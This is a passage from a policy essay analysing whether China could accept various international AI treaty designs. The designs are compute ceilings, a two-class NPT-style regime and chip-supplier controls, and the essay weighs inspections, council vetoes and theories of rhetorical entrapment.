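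Some Chinese scholars have gone beyond a supply ban and proposed something close to a nonproliferation bargain. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines for AI. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who advises the government on AI governance. The signatories wanted governments to register large training runs and to make access to world markets depend on audited safety rules. They also wanted to stop the most dangerous technology from spreading while sharing AI's benefits widely. However, they did not speak for the Chinese government, and they left open which states could train frontier models.

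### One ceiling for every state

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute fears that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP in every country that joins. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse, while smaller runs need no approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared and monitored facility.

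That ceiling is a twentieth of the largest known Chinese training run and a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. At the chip rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million, so Uganda could afford to train a new model as large as the treaty allows anyone to train. In that sense, countries would develop AI on much more equal terms than they do now, because the treaty would stop the leading countries from training larger models. It would also leave most adaptation of existing models unrestricted. Sunbird could train its 14-billion-parameter model on about 120 billion more tokens before it needed the inspectors' approval.

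But the equality applies only to new models. Companies could keep running the models they had already trained and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. American companies would therefore keep the best closed models, and China, which normally matches such models about seven months later, would face a lasting gap in ability.

The treaty would share decision-making power much less equally than it applies its ceiling. An Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. Each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the treaty from day to day. The council could also amend the treaty by itself. Nigeria could recommend an amendment, but the council would not have to adopt it. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites would need the council's consensus, so China could block inspections on its own territory but Nigeria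 could not. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, but they leave its membership to negotiation.

The chip rules would probably interest Beijing most. Parties to the treaty could normally buy AI chips from each other, so Chinese companies could get the Nvidia chips that Washington now withholds. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus, so Washington could veto them. The treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips. China could therefore buy the best chips but would have little chance of learning to make them.

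Inspections would go much further than anything China has accepted in AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research, including resident auditors, interviews with researchers and monitoring software on work computers. Inspectors cannot rely on finding chips, because developers needed less than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. American officials would therefore want to interview researchers at DeepSeek, and Chinese officials could demand the same access to researchers at OpenAI. The draft also has governments offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

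Beijing would struggle even more to defend the enforcement rules. If sanctions and other measures failed, parties could sabotage, seize or bomb data centres that a state was using to develop superintelligence, even if that state had never signed. Chinese diplomats have condemned unilateral coercive measures for years, so they could hardly tell Brazil that a treaty should permit air strikes on non-members. Requiring approval from the UN Security Council would help, since China has a veto there, but waiting for that approval could delay action in an emergency.

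Beijing could defend the ceiling by citing the phrase "equal rules" and its calls for human control over AI. The council would be harder to defend because it would be an exclusive group of two. The Initiative mentions a special responsibility of "major countries", but only for military AI.

Whether China would accept the treaty depends largely on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree. If both became worried, the United States might be more reluctant than China, since the paper lists the loss of the American lead among the treaty's costs.

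### A treaty with two classes of state

Under an AI treaty modelled on the NPT, China would have to secure a place among the holders, accept inspections and turn its voluntary aid into a legal obligation. The United States would have the same duties and also have to persuade allies such as Japan, South Korea and France not to become holders. India and the Gulf states would have to rely on suppliers they do not control.

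This design would give China higher rank and fewer rivals than any of the others, but it would be the hardest to explain to developing countries. Chinese diplomats already support treating states differently in climate talks, where they insist on "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that rich countries that industrialised first must do more to cut emissions. A two-class AI treaty would instead place the heavier burden on the countries that are behind, so a delegate from Kenya could quote the phrase against China.

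Beijing would therefore have to emphasise what the other states received. A minimal promise of access, such as running Kimi K3 on 16 chips in each of 130 developing countries, would cost about $55 million a year at the assumed rental price. Providing a hundred times as many chips per country, enough to serve many more people, would take 208,000 chips and cost about $5.5 billion a year. China could probably pay for the larger promise, but it would need American chips to keep it.

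China also cannot be sure that negotiators would count it as a frontier AI holder. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and their leading companies build frontier AI together, and considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. If the allies trained the frontier models and controlled the chips, there would again be two classes of country, with China in the lower one.

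### Control by the states that supply chips

Belfield also proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would build on American export controls. States would first create an international agency to set safety rules for frontier training and check that governments enforced them. Chip-producing countries would then sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Stockpiling chips would not protect a state for long, because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive.

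Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part. Every other country, including China, could comply or go without. Belfield says the present controls aim chiefly to limit adversaries, particularly China, and thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Belfield acknowledges that such a system could look as unfair as the NPT and antagonise Beijing, but argues that the controls already exist and an agreement would at least offer China a way to get them loosened.

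That is better than having no way, but China would have to submit to judges appointed by its rivals. The chips might also contain remote controls, such as a component Belfield describes that would need regular approval from another party to keep a chip working properly. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it had weakened for the Chinese market, so they would hardly welcome an openly acknowledged switch. Scher and colleagues mention a reciprocal version, in which American and Chinese officials could each shut down the other's chips. Beijing could present that as common security, but a switch that only Washington controlled would be technology denial.

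Beijing's stated principles give it no grounds for defending the agreement as written, because a closed group would obstruct other countries' development and give them no vote. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it might join a similar group for AI that it had helped to found. But it has few advanced chips to sell, so its main contribution would be a promise not to supply the states that the group excluded.

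The chip agreement would affect what else China accepted even if China never joined it, because Washington could pursue it without Chinese consent. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating computing power, for instance through export controls, leaves fewer governments whose participation is crucial. They add that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserved its lead. A Chinese leader who expected years of tighter controls might prefer a common ceiling that came with access to chips, while one who expected Huawei to catch up would have less reason to agree now.

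| Design | China | United States | Other states | Equal-right claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on supplying non-state actors | Ends open release of dangerous models | Binds its own developers to the same rule | Police their developers | Equal rules, less open source |
| One ceiling for all | Stops frontier training, admits inspectors | Does the same and gives up most of its lead | Accept the ceiling and a council of two | Equal rules, unequal voice |
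| Two classes | Keeps training, owes access and aid | Keeps training, restrains its allies | Forgo the frontier | Unequal rules, guaranteed help |
| Supplier control of chips | Complies with outside judges or goes without chips | Leads the suppliers | Comply or go without chips | Obstruction and unequal voice |

### Does the rhetoric bind Beijing?

China has told developing countries since 2023 that AI must not belong to a few states. Such statements can trap a government, according to the theory of rhetorical entrapment. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig developed it in 2001 to explain why the European Union agreed to admit countries from the former communist bloc. Several members, including France, expected to lose money or influence through enlargement. But western European governments had said for decades that their community was open to European democracies. Supporters of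 enlargement kept quoting those statements, and the opponents could not turn the candidates away without looking dishonest, so they gave in, although enlargement was no more in their interest than before.

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, takes the opposite view, that governments can break their principles without serious consequences. He describes the international system as "organized hypocrisy", in which rulers endorse a norm such as sovereignty, violate it when they have a strong interest in doing so, and endorse it again afterwards. On this view, China could sign a two-class treaty, say that "develop" had always meant building applications, and keep claiming that all countries may develop AI equally.

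The conditions that made entrapment work in Europe are mostly missing in China's case. EU members dealt with each other constantly and thought of themselves as a community of democracies, and the candidates had powerful supporters among them, including Germany and Britain. Many of the governments that hear China's speeches depend on Chinese trade, and they seem not to have commented on its draft export controls. India, which has its own AI ambitions, is the government most likely to hold China to what it has said, but Beijing may care less about embarrassment in front of a rival than in front of its partners.

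China's actions so far fit both theories. Its draft controls grant automatic licences for open releases. A government concerned about keeping its promises would do this, but so would one whose companies profit from publishing their models. A refusal to join a two-class treaty would also be ambiguous, because Beijing might cite equal rights when its real objection was to inspectors or to staying in second place.

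A better test would be a case in which the principle conflicts with China's interests. Suppose WAICO members quoted the Initiative and asked for seats on a treaty's council. If Beijing supported them even though this weakened its own veto and Washington conceded nothing in return, that would be good evidence of entrapment. If Beijing signed without getting them seats, and WAICO kept its members and China lost no votes at the UN, the other view would look stronger. Accounts of China's internal debates would be better evidence still, because they could show whether officials worried about their reputation before deciding or looked for a justification afterwards.

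On present evidence, China's rhetoric would probably affect the terms it asked for more than its decision to sign. But if Beijing can drop its principles easily, its signature may also be less reliable. Finke assumes that signatories could not switch off each other's AI, and concludes that a great power would comply mainly because cheating would damage its reputation. If concern for its reputation constrains China so little, its treaty partners would need much stronger inspections.

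### Would China's support persuade anyone else?

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by using sanctions if that failed. China's support could help by making the treaty look fairer, or by leaving other states with no alternative supplier.

Little evidence suggests that China's endorsement would make a treaty limiting AI look fairer. China's 2021 resolution on access to peaceful technology failed to win over Brazil, India and Argentina. If China endorsed a limit on AI, critics could call it a monopoly shared by the United States and China instead of an American one.

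Removing the alternative to signing would be more effective. A state that rejected an American treaty today could still download Chinese models and perhaps buy Huawei's chips. If China stopped supplying states outside the treaty, many would sign even if they thought the terms were unjust. China would lose standing with them because it would be enforcing the kind of exclusion it used to condemn.

China's influence is also strongest over countries that are unlikely to train frontier models. India, Japan, South Korea and France would not give up their ambitions just because Beijing had, and India might become less willing to. But the countries China can influence still matter, because some could become the "compute havens" that Belfield worries about, states that would host large data centres without enforcing safety rules. Kazakhstan could become one, since it has cheap electricity and no frontier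 developer. China would have a better chance than Washington of dissuading it, because Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO.

China would lose less standing if it discussed the terms with Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa before settling them with Washington, and won those countries seats on the council. It could then say that it had bargained on behalf of developing countries. If it presented them with a finished treaty, India could replace China as the advocate of the excluded countries.

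But nearly 200 governments could not agree fast enough to keep limits on computing power up to date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year. If that continued, negotiators would have to cut a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^22 after three years to keep permitted AI systems at the same level of ability. The draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately, for thirty days, when delay would be dangerous. The wider membership could still decide less urgent matters, such as exemptions for medical research or who joins the council.

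### Terms that would change the answer

A time limit would make a freeze easier for Beijing to defend. Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Signatories would then raise the limits in steps. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and a state that withdrew would have to give up its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

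Developing countries would have good reason to distrust a time limit that the holders could extend. The NPT's parties originally agreed to it for 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A treaty would protect states without frontier AI better if it expired unless most of them voted to renew it. However, Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the waiting period preparing to speed up, which would favour the companies with the most chips.

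A two-class treaty would also need a way for states outside the frontier to join the holders. It could admit any state that secured its model weights, opened its data centres to inspectors and passed agreed safety tests, rather than setting a cutoff date as the NPT does. Admission could not require the holders' consensus, because China could then block India, as it has in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Beijing might well oppose such an admission rule, even though it follows from China's own principle that all countries may develop AI equally.

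A state that had given up training its own models would need access that continued even during a dispute with the supplier, so a paid service would not be enough. An international facility might hold copies of the models and run them for every member, under rules that no single holder could suspend. That would keep the weights away from terrorists and still honour the promise of help. But the holders would have to hand over some of their most valuable technology, and China's draft export controls suggest it would be reluctant to do so.

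Limits on the countries that hold frontier AI would change the bargain most. Suppose these countries could use no more computation to train a model than Grok 4 required, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while everyone else was limited to 10^25. The gap between the limits would be fifty to one, but it would not grow. China's largest known training run used only twice the lower limit, so Beijing would have good reason to ask for chips before accepting either limit.

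With all these terms, developing countries could reasonably accept a two-class treaty, but China would lose much of its reason to want one. It would have to admit India if India qualified, supply states it had quarrelled with and stop trying to overtake the United States by training larger models. China would probably find a common ceiling easier to accept if it got access to chips and more countries had seats on the council. The ban on supplying non-state actors is the only one of the four designs that China could agree to without asking developing countries to accept an exception for it.
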